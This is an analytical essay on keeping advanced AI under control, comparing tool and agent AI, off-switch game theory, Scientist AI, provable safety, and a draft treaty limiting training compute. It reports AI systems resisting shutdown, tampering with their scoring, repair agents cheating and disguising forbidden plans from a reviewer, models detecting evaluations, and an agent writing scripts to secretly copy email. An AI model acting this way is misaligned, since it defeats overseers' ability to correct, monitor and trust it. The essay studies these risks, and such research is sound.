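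Drexler uses translation to show that a system can have broad knowledge and still perform a narrow task. A superb translator would need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. Any effort spent on something else would make it slower and more expensive. Drexler concludes that broad knowledge, even at a superhuman level, need not lead to plans for influencing the world.

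He then argues that recursive self-improvement, which many people imagine as a machine rewriting itself, doesn't require any single system to modify itself. AI research consists of tasks that people now do, such as designing chips, writing training algorithms, building tests, and searching for better network designs. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too, and each advance will speed up the next. Because the tasks are only loosely connected, different systems can do them, and the technology as a whole improves much as it does now. Such an industry could build a self-rewriting agent, but doing so would be harder, and the industry wouldn't need one.

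People can direct this process from outside. Drexler distinguishes three roles: in participation, a person does one of the steps and may hold up the rest; in guidance, people set objectives and judge results; and in monitoring, they watch for danger and intervene. Guidance and monitoring don't have to slow research down.

His argument also depends on separating learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. If an injury stopped the expert from forming new memories, she could still solve hard problems. The two abilities usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that no longer learns. A fixed version is much easier to control because customers use the same system that passed the tests.

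Drexler also answers the fear that a clever adviser will manipulate its client. Suppose a plan is worth *V* if the client follows it and nothing otherwise, and the client follows it with probability *p*. An adviser trained to produce results maximises *p* × *V*, so it can raise its score by flattering the client or hiding risks to increase *p*. An adviser trained to maximise *V* alone gains nothing by persuasion. If one plan is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of acceptance, and another is worth 8 and has a 90% chance, the adviser trained for results recommends the second (7.2 against 5). The adviser trained on *V* alone recommends the first plan and leaves the client to decide.

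This removes the reward for manipulation during training, but it doesn't help a client who cannot understand the plan. Companies selling advice may also abandon this approach because, as Drexler points out, they compete for customers, and the most appealing advice may sell best even when it is bad.

### Who decides about a bridge

Drexler sketches how separate services could carry out engineering design. Applied to a bridge, the division of work might look like this:

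| Service | What it does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting | Turns conversation and sketches into a precise specification | What the bridge is for, what it may cost and what it must not disturb |
| Proposing | Generates thousands of designs that fit the specification | Nothing yet |
| Testing | Simulates each design under traffic, wind and flood | How large a safety margin to require |
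| Checking | Searches the best designs for faults, broken rules and side effects | Which problems rule a design out, and whether to call in outside engineers |
| Presenting | Shows a few designs with different costs, benefits and risks | Which one to build, if any |
| Monitoring | Compares the finished bridge with the predictions | When to repair or close it |

Nobody needs to approve each of the thousands of rejected designs, because they affect no one. People decide when money, land or lives are at stake. No service has the task of getting the bridge built, so concealing a crack or winning over the city council wouldn't help any of them do its task. The checking service should also have different developers and training data from the proposing service, since two copies of one system are likely to miss the same fault.

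A new drug cannot be tested entirely on a computer. It has to be tested in cells, then animals, then patients. Law and medical ethics already require human approval at those stages, and Drexler regards this oversight as part of the task rather than an obstacle to it. Drug development would therefore lose less by keeping people in charge than would a business in which machines could otherwise do everything in seconds.

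Drexler doesn't claim that his model is safe in itself. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A full range of services would include building dangerous agents, and he thinks people will probably build them unless someone actively prevents it. Interacting services might also start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. In a later post, which *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes, he said he takes the importance of worries about agents for granted.

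### Why customers and developers may prefer agents

Gwern accepts that tools might be safer but thinks people won't stay with them. His economic argument begins with Amdahl's law. If one step takes a fraction *h* of a process's total time, speeding up the other steps can never make the process more than 1/*h* times faster. Suppose a design job takes a machine nine hours and a human reviewer one. If the machine becomes a thousand times faster, its share shrinks to about half a minute, but the job still takes an hour. A competitor who drops the reviewer can do more than 100 jobs in that hour.

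The human reviewer may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. Gwern writes that from around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so people may remain useful for much longer in work where they disagree about what counts as success.

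He also questions whether Google Maps, the standard example of a tool, is one. It changes traffic because millions of drivers follow its directions, and Google can measure how each change to the program affects use. YouTube went further. It still showed users only a list of suggestions, but it replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one trained on the later effects of its recommendations. One of its developers called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said the new system could lead users towards "a different state".

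The learning argument is less familiar, and Gwern considers it more important. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, while an agent can choose what to look at next. Suppose engineers know that a type of cable snaps at some load between zero and 1,000 tonnes, and they want to find that load to within a tonne. They need roughly a thousand tests if they choose loads at random, but only ten if each test uses the midpoint of the remaining range. On simple problems of this kind, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

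Acting also exposes a system to situations missing from its training data. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that no person had recorded. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so data from them contain no examples of how to recover from those mistakes. A tool trained on such data may have harmless aims but perform badly as soon as conditions become unusual.

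Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so it can match a tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that developers cannot get docile tools simply by wanting them, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

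### What Drexler can still answer

The learning argument is weaker against Drexler than against a strict version of the tool proposal. In his model, a development system may choose its data, run experiments and play millions of games against itself, and the developer then releases a fixed product. AlphaGo's self-play took place inside a computer and affected nobody. Choosing the next training example is barely an action, and it carries much less risk than acting with access to bank accounts. Drexler's model is a weaker answer when a system can learn the important lessons only outside the laboratory. To learn how to run a company, for example, a system will at some point have to make decisions in one.

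Drexler can also accept much of the economic argument, because his services include agents. He expects people to want systems that plan and act, and he counts self-driving vehicles among the products of his model. But he denies that anyone has a compelling reason to build a general agent that pursues open-ended goals and transforms itself. Gwern's proof shows that a system with the option of acting performs at least as well as one without, but not that it needs unlimited scope. The proof also leaves out what trust, insurance and accidents cost the owner. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay agents, but he expects the pressure to build them to continue.

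Drexler accepts that machines will take over tactical decisions, such as steering a defensive missile or trading shares within milliseconds, because anyone who waits for a person to decide will lose. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so he expects senior leaders to keep their authority without falling behind. This is plausible for a company that chooses its markets once a year. But most work, including the ordinary office work for which firms have started to use agents, involves neither split-second reactions nor grand strategy.

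### What firms did in 2025 and 2026

If tools tend to become agents, the change should be visible in what companies buy. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that larger companies were moving much faster than smaller ones from experimenting with agents to scaling them. But across organisations of all sizes, few had got that far in any one part of their business. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Chatbots remain well ahead, at 47% of respondents against about two in ten for agents, according to ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*.

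Other surveys found that companies usually give agents very little authority. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported that 89% of large American companies used agentic AI, but that 78% would limit agents to reading company directories. Only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. Sostav's *Only 10% of companies allow AI agents to make decisions without human involvement* describes a Tata Consultancy Services study of more than 1,300 executives, which found that one company in ten lets agents make decisions in several business functions without asking a person.

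Firms have moved in the direction Gwern predicted, but most have kept the approvals he expects them to drop. Their reasons suggest this restraint may be temporary. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 70% of 501 American business leaders named an inability to trust and govern agents as a barrier. The research company Forrester calls the expense of logging and defending every autonomous action a "trust tax", according to ITPro's *Most enterprises are still unprepared to operationalize it*. If better auditing reduces that expense, firms will have less reason to wait. In the Deloitte survey, 61% of leaders expected agents to run most of their processes with little or no human involvement by 2030, though only 16% thought their processes were ready for it. These forecasts are weak evidence about 2030, but they show what the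 leaders are aiming for.

One software project shows how much time a firm can save by not waiting for people. Jarred Sumner, co-founder of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, now works for Anthropic. In 2026 he used the company's coding agent to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took less than two weeks and produced about a million lines. Anthropic says migrations of production code used to take years. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes 64 agents working in parallel, with two adversarial reviews of every change. They rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days. Nothing compiled at first, and the agents spent about 12 hours fixing roughly 1,600 errors.

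Sumner could not have approved each step, since just reading a million lines at one line a second, without sleep, would take 11.5 days. In an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he says he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the work, reading outputs for problems and telling the agent to correct the process. He trusted the result largely because of a test suite with a million checks that worked in either language. Sumner says that Anthropic's coding product has used the new version since June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy, which confirms that the code is in use, though it could still have hidden faults.

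The project supports both sides. Sumner's speed came from removing human approval, which fits the economic argument. But the agents had one bounded task, separate systems proposed and checked the changes, and a person guided the work and chose to accept the result. This is close to what Drexler recommends. The project also had unusual advantages. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and the tests already existed. Few hospitals or government departments could write a million tests for what they do.

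### Delegation that people can take back

Bun's engineers could also change their minds, because the original code still existed. They could have thrown away the new version and lost only a couple of weeks. An operator can safely hand over much more when mistakes are reversible and people can resume the work themselves. Approval before each action matters most when mistakes can't be undone or people can't take the work back.

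Some delegation is irreversible because the agent's actions can't be undone or stopped in time. Nobody can recall a missile that has hit its target, and a trading program can lose a fortune before anyone can shut it off. This complicates Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy. He notes that people may deliberate for years over a strategy that includes an immediate response to an attack. If a machine triggers that response, leaders can withdraw its authority before the crisis but not during it.

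Delegation can also become irreversible slowly, as people lose the ability to do the work themselves. Managers at the technology company Cisco can switch off an agent that brings no return, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. Cisco also wants AI to write all the code for 70% of its products by the end of 2027. Switching off one agent will still be easy, but the company may have few engineers who know the code well enough to take over. Bun will have the same problem if its programmers develop the Rust version for years and forget the old one.

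Most companies can probably still take their work back from agents, because they have added agents to existing processes rather than replacing those processes. That may change, since 31% of leaders in the Deloitte survey expected to have rebuilt their processes around agents by 2028 and 74% by 2030, News Anyway reports. Firms gained from electric motors by rebuilding their processes, but rebuilding also removes the older way of working that they could otherwise return to. Few companies are preparing to lose that option. In the Tata study, 90% of executives said the freedom to work with different AI models and providers mattered to their investment decisions, but only 7% of companies had a company-wide plan to keep operating through a change of provider, according to Sostav. A plan to continue without agents would require much more, including staff who can still do the work.

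A company that keeps such staff bears a cost its competitors can avoid, just as a company that sells only tools gives up customers who want agents. Karnofsky recognised in 2012 that some developers would release agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought the right response was to stop people from launching unsafe ones. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's Tool AI programme would use legal limits to do this.

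## The case that control needs new science

Even if a law kept agents off the market, developers would still need a way to build a very capable system that reliably does what they intend, and many researchers think nobody knows how yet. Developers train a modern system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until its answers and actions score well, but they can't read from those numbers what the system has learned to pursue.

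### Four steps to losing control

The argument that this could end in a loss of control has four steps:

1. People can't write down everything they want, so the goal they give a system is incomplete.
2. Training favours whatever conduct scores well, which may not be the conduct they intended.
3. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to prevent people from stopping it.
4. The more capable the system, the more harm each of these gaps can do.

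Suppose a hospital trains a system to shorten waiting times. The system could meet the target by booking the quickest cases first, because nobody specified that the sickest patients matter more. If its score is calculated from hospital records, altering the records would raise the score just as treating people would. Switching the system off would make waits longer again, so its goal gives it a reason to stop a manager from doing that. A strong system might find all of these shortcuts and conceal them, though a weak one would probably find none.

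Many observations support the first step. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies of existing systems that met the stated goal but missed the intended one, as the boat-racing program did. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares stated goals to laws. Nobody can draft a law without loopholes, and people who stand to profit from a loophole work hard to find it.

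Researchers have also seen parts of the second step. Sometimes a system learns a goal that produces good behaviour in training and safety tests but different behaviour after release. This can happen even when the developers stated the intended goal perfectly. A system may also interfere with the mechanism that scores it. Bengio and colleagues note that a leading developer had already caught one model trying and failing to do this.

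The third step is mostly theory. A system doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown because, as Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which models resisted shutdown when their objectives were incomplete. These experiments give the theory some support by showing that resistance can occur, but they don't show that most goals produce it.

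The fourth step has the least evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues argue for it by analogy: a grandmaster beats a novice at chess, and humans dominate other species because they make better plans. Bengio's 2025 paper adds that some current systems became more prone to deception when developers trained them with more compute. But nobody has observed a system that outperforms people at nearly everything and has goals that conflict with theirs.

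Someone could accept all four steps and still deny that control needs *new* science, because known methods might close the gaps as they appear. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that researchers have investigated the problem extensively without finding a convincing solution, which suggests it is fundamentally hard. But that record could also reflect a young field that has had capable systems to experiment on for only a few years, so it isn't enough to settle the question.

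### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot wants whatever is good for a particular human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to allow the action or press the switch.

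Suppose the robot estimates that its planned action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0 in both cases.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (90%) | If the action is bad (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 9 |
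| Wait for a human who errs at rate *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 9 − 11*e* |

Waiting for an infallible human is worth 9, compared with 7 for acting, because she blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. If she makes mistakes with probability *e*, sometimes blocking a good action and sometimes allowing a bad one, waiting is worth 9 − 11*e*. This exceeds the value of acting only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%.

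If a more confident robot gives the action a 99% chance of being good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it should wait only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. If the robot is certain, any chance of human error is a reason to bypass her, which is dangerous because the robot could be wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the general result with a quantity Δ, the robot's gain from waiting compared with its next best option:

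Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here *U* is the action's value to the human, E is the average over the robot's beliefs about *U*, and π(*U*) is the probability that she allows the action. In the example, Δ is 2 − 11*e*. They prove that if the human decides rationally, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. But if she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from her choice, and waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off.

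An AI system is not always right to defer to people. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off, since the car knows what it should do and the child doesn't. The worry is that advanced AI might come to see every adult the same way. As a system improves, it should become less uncertain about what to do, and human errors become larger by comparison. Both changes weaken its reason to defer.

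Designers could make the machine less sure of itself than its evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions available to it. The result also depends on how people err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of human error and any belief the machine might hold, because the original assumptions are usually unrealistic.

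The game also covers only one decision, with the human as the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what she wants from another source, it might disable the switch first, investigate, and then decide for itself. Most importantly, the model assumes a robot that already wants what is good for the human, so it shows why such a robot might accept correction but not how to train one.

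### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In 2025, Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would avoid the problem of choosing the right goal by having no goals. It would combine a model of the world, which generates theories to explain data, with a system that uses those theories to answer questions. They want it to help scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and support research on safer superintelligence.

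LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, has since described the central component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05. A language model, by contrast, first learns to continue text, so it may also learn to imitate the flattery, deceit and self-interest of the people who wrote that text.

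To prevent this, LawZero would sort the training data before the Predictor learns from them. It would record measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code as facts, and almost everything else as claims that someone made. If a thousand websites claim that a diet cures cancer, the data would show only that the claim was made a thousand times, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether the diet works.

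A system with no human drives might still learn to influence what it predicts. LawZero's example is a Brazilian footballer who forecasts his own World Cup match. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. LawZero therefore trains the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never rewards it for what happens after it answers. LawZero calls this property consequence-invariance.

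A separate guardrail decides whether to release each answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The guardrail then uses the Predictor to estimate how likely giving this answer is to lead to serious harm, compared with giving none. That estimate is 30%, so the guardrail withholds the answer.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues argues mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. It bounds the probability by *C* × *R*. If all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share by. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that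 *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination.

These arguments concern the two numbers but do not measure them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The design also lacks a finished procedure for sorting the data, and everything else in it depends on that sorting. If a sorting program labelled propaganda as measurement, the Predictor would learn falsehoods as facts.

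The argument covers only the danger that a Predictor develops hidden goals. It leaves out ordinary mistakes, deliberate misuse, interacting Predictors, and agents that developers build on top of a Predictor. The last omission matters most commercially because customers want systems that act. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that Bengio now believes he can turn the Predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would work that well in practice, and think it may arrive too late because leading companies are advancing quickly.

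### Proof instead of testing

Guaranteed safe AI, the programme that Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and colleagues set out in 2024, does not require anyone to understand a system's inner workings, as long as someone can prove enough about what it will do. The proof needs a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which checks whether the system meets the specification in the world as modelled.

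For a drone that delivers medicine, the specification might require it to stay in permitted airspace and at least five metres from people. The world model would cover wind, battery failures and how pedestrians move. The verifier would either prove that the drone always meets the specification or calculate an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Engineers already do similar work for robots, drones and aircraft controllers.

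Dalrymple and colleagues want proof of safety because testing can find faults but can't show that none remain. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of release. Driving a million miles without human help shows a self-driving car's safety only under the conditions of those miles, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to the car.

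Some who argue that control needs new science compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports their case for theory, but it also shows that people used bridges for years before the theory was adequate, which they could do because one collapse did not destroy every other bridge.

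Extending the method from a drone to a general assistant is an unsolved problem. Nobody has a formal definition of "harm" that covers all the advice a chatbot might give. A model of how people will react may have to be so complicated that no person can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a range of possible human reactions and proving safety for all of them, although a wide enough range could rule out most useful actions.

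Small errors in the world model also add up over the long plans that people want agents to carry out. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof covering *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guarantee is 99.9% for a single step but about 37% for a plan of 1,000 steps.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would need an accurate picture of the world, so an accurate world model must be possible. That seems right, but people might still be unable to read the model or establish that it is accurate.

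### What computability theory rules out

Some writers think no amount of research can provide such assurance. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) base their argument on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will stop or run for ever.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will hurt people. If one existed, it could also determine whether a harmless program ever stops. Adding a harmful instruction to the end of the harmless program would create a combined program that hurts people only if the original part finishes, so checking the combination for harm would show whether the original stops. Turing showed that nothing can determine this for every program.

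The proof is sound, but it applies to word processors as much as to a superintelligence, and people use word processors safely without a universal checker. It also concerns a very demanding kind of control, which blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. Turing's result doesn't rule out a checker that rejects any program it can't prove safe. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs but never allow a harmful one.

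Engineers can also design programs so that proofs about them are possible. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a standard neural network always finishes its calculation, because it performs a fixed number of steps, so in principle someone could check its output for every possible input. This is impossible in practice, since even 300 bits, less than a line of text, can take more values than there are atoms in the observable universe. It takes less computation to check each output as it appears and replace any that fails with a safe default.

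Agents make this harder because they run a model repeatedly, using each result to choose the next step. The whole process may never end, even though each step does. Limiting the number of steps restores the guarantee of stopping. But Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always stops is not necessarily aligned, and that someone still has to define what counts as an acceptable output.

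Alfonseca and colleagues expected this kind of verification to be useless for superintelligence, because a superintelligence would take the state of the whole world as its input. They may be right about the difficulty, but their theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem does support designing systems for verification from the start, since no method is guaranteed to work on whatever program training happens to produce.

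### Repairing failures that people can measure

Developers have recently made progress without proofs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents could do some of the work of fixing such failures. The researchers, from Anthropic and Berkeley, chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and trying them on a small open-weight model. A separate program scored the results and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

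For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to most of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Twenty-eight safety researchers had supplied ideas for seven of the failures, and on those the agents' best methods beat the best human ones. Chen and colleagues say the comparison favours the agents, because each person's idea was tried once, without revision, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

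The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. For sycophancy, the full system closed 23% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score in one comparison and 29% in another.

Another trial is closer to what companies would need. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples and 60 hours of work, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The score may be somewhat too high, because Sonnet 5 had guided its search with the same kind of audit that produced it. Still, the trial suggests that one generation of models could help correct the next.

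The repairers also needed monitoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. The agent usually resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program reviewing it. This is the second step of the misalignment argument, and it appeared in the system meant to help solve the problem.

Fixing one failure can also cause another. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to the Hindustan Times, the company suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read.

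All these repairs depend on having a test that reveals the failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about research that people can't easily check. Even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone, their work may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a company could then release a misaligned system, sincerely believing it is safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work.

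### Deception as an engineering problem

The study supports Narayanan and Kapoor's description of deception as an engineering problem. The agents used familiar kinds of training, mostly on the small models' own outputs, and had no stronger model to copy. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. If a new form of deception appears, a company can write a test for it and start again, much as software firms repair security flaws.

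But they reduced one particular kind of deception, in which a model under pressure states something it has otherwise shown it knows to be false. A system that behaves well whenever it detects a test is a different problem, because it could get an excellent score both before and after the repair while its behaviour in ordinary use stayed the same. Bengio's 2026 paper cites research by Abdelnabi and Salem in which models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Researchers at LawZero have also raised the possibility that a model could recognise when it is being trained, because developers sometimes add a different kind of random noise during training than during use.

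A model can recognise a test without plotting to pass it, since it may simply have learned that some questions look like exam questions. Either way, developers learn less from a good result. They need tests that a model can't tell from real use, or a reliable way to read its internal workings. Chen and colleagues list the first as future research. Until one of these exists, this part of the problem needs new science as well as engineering.

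The engineering view is therefore well supported for failures that people can deliberately cause, measure and survive. It has much less support where people can't judge the system's work or recover from its first serious deception.

Safety cases would force developers to say which situation they are in. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) would apply the idea to development, which would include training, as well as to release. That is much harder, because the developer has to argue about how a system that doesn't exist yet will behave.

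A company could rely on earlier tests, known repairs and strict isolation when making a modest improvement to an existing model, but for superintelligence it would have to explain how it had solved a problem for which Hubinger says there is no plan. Some people who agree with him want companies to spend any additional money on external safeguards, and others want development to stop until the science exists.

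## The case for limiting development by law

Those who want development to wait until scientists know how to control advanced AI need a law, because a company that stops on its own leaves the work to its rivals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that nobody today can build a superintelligence that stays under control, so everyone must stop trying. Anthony Aguirre wants AI to remain a tool, and he thinks companies will turn it into something else unless governments prevent them.

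### A failure nobody could correct

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would cause human extinction. They call for a prohibition instead of relying on further research because they believe engineers could not learn from failures as they usually do. A system able to overpower humanity could also keep people from switching it off and trying again. The first serious failure would then be impossible to correct, whichever company or country caused it.

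Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the institute Karnofsky criticised in 2012. They doubt developers will solve alignment in time, because easier problems remain unsolved. Users can still get models to produce what their developers forbid, and models still exploit flaws in their scoring and lie to users. This is good evidence that current training is unreliable, but weaker evidence of how hard the remaining problems are. The repairs Chen and colleagues reported in August 2026 suggest that ordinary work can reduce at least some of these failures.

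Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, so the draft doesn't depend on the book's near-certainty. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Governments already demand precautions against much smaller risks, such as nuclear accidents. But nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of an accident partly from how often pumps and valves fail, whereas the figures for AI are personal judgments about systems that don't exist yet.

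On this view, a halt in one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without binding anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Supporters of legal limits also reject waiting for clearer warning signs, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to police its use as well as the training of other dangerous models.

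### What the draft would forbid

The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
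| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology |
| Above 10²³, when further training an existing model | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit the computation used in training. Companies were already exceeding their proposed limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models, so people would keep the version of ChatGPT they had, but OpenAI could not train a larger successor.

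A limit on operations alone would weaken every year. Better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level at which monitoring starts. Progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer design cut the requirement about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

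The agreement would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing work in the prohibited categories. The same controls would cover research on faster AI chips, but work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate models, could continue. The boundary would be hard to draw, because a method that makes medical models cheaper to train may do the same for general ones.

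The halt could last decades. Before lifting it, governments might ask for a years-long record of solving alignment problems and for wide agreement that the methods work on superintelligence. But researchers would have to build that record on weaker systems, and Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in stronger ones.

### Chips, inspectors and informants

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some governments might continue development despite a ban, so a treaty would need monitoring and enforcement. The draft treaty would first require each country to find, within 120 days, every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

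A cluster at that limit would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model but would struggle to train a banned one. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes a machine needed to produce them.

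Inspectors would then have to tell whether a data centre was running an old model or training a new one. They could measure its electricity use and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, or repeat a declared calculation to see whether the result matched. They could also require slow connections between the chips, because training needs much faster links than running a finished model does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

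Forbidden research is harder to detect from outside. Scher and colleagues rely on how few people can do it, and they estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and track where they work, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

Any member could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve the inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force to disable a project, and the others would promise not to retaliate.

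The drafters don't claim that governments are ready for such a treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the book's website, says that they are not policymakers and that the text is an illustration. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) would forbid any system that matches or exceeds the most capable humans in all three of autonomy (independence of action), generality (the range of tasks a system can adapt to), and intelligence (competence at those tasks). He calls this closing the gates to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence.

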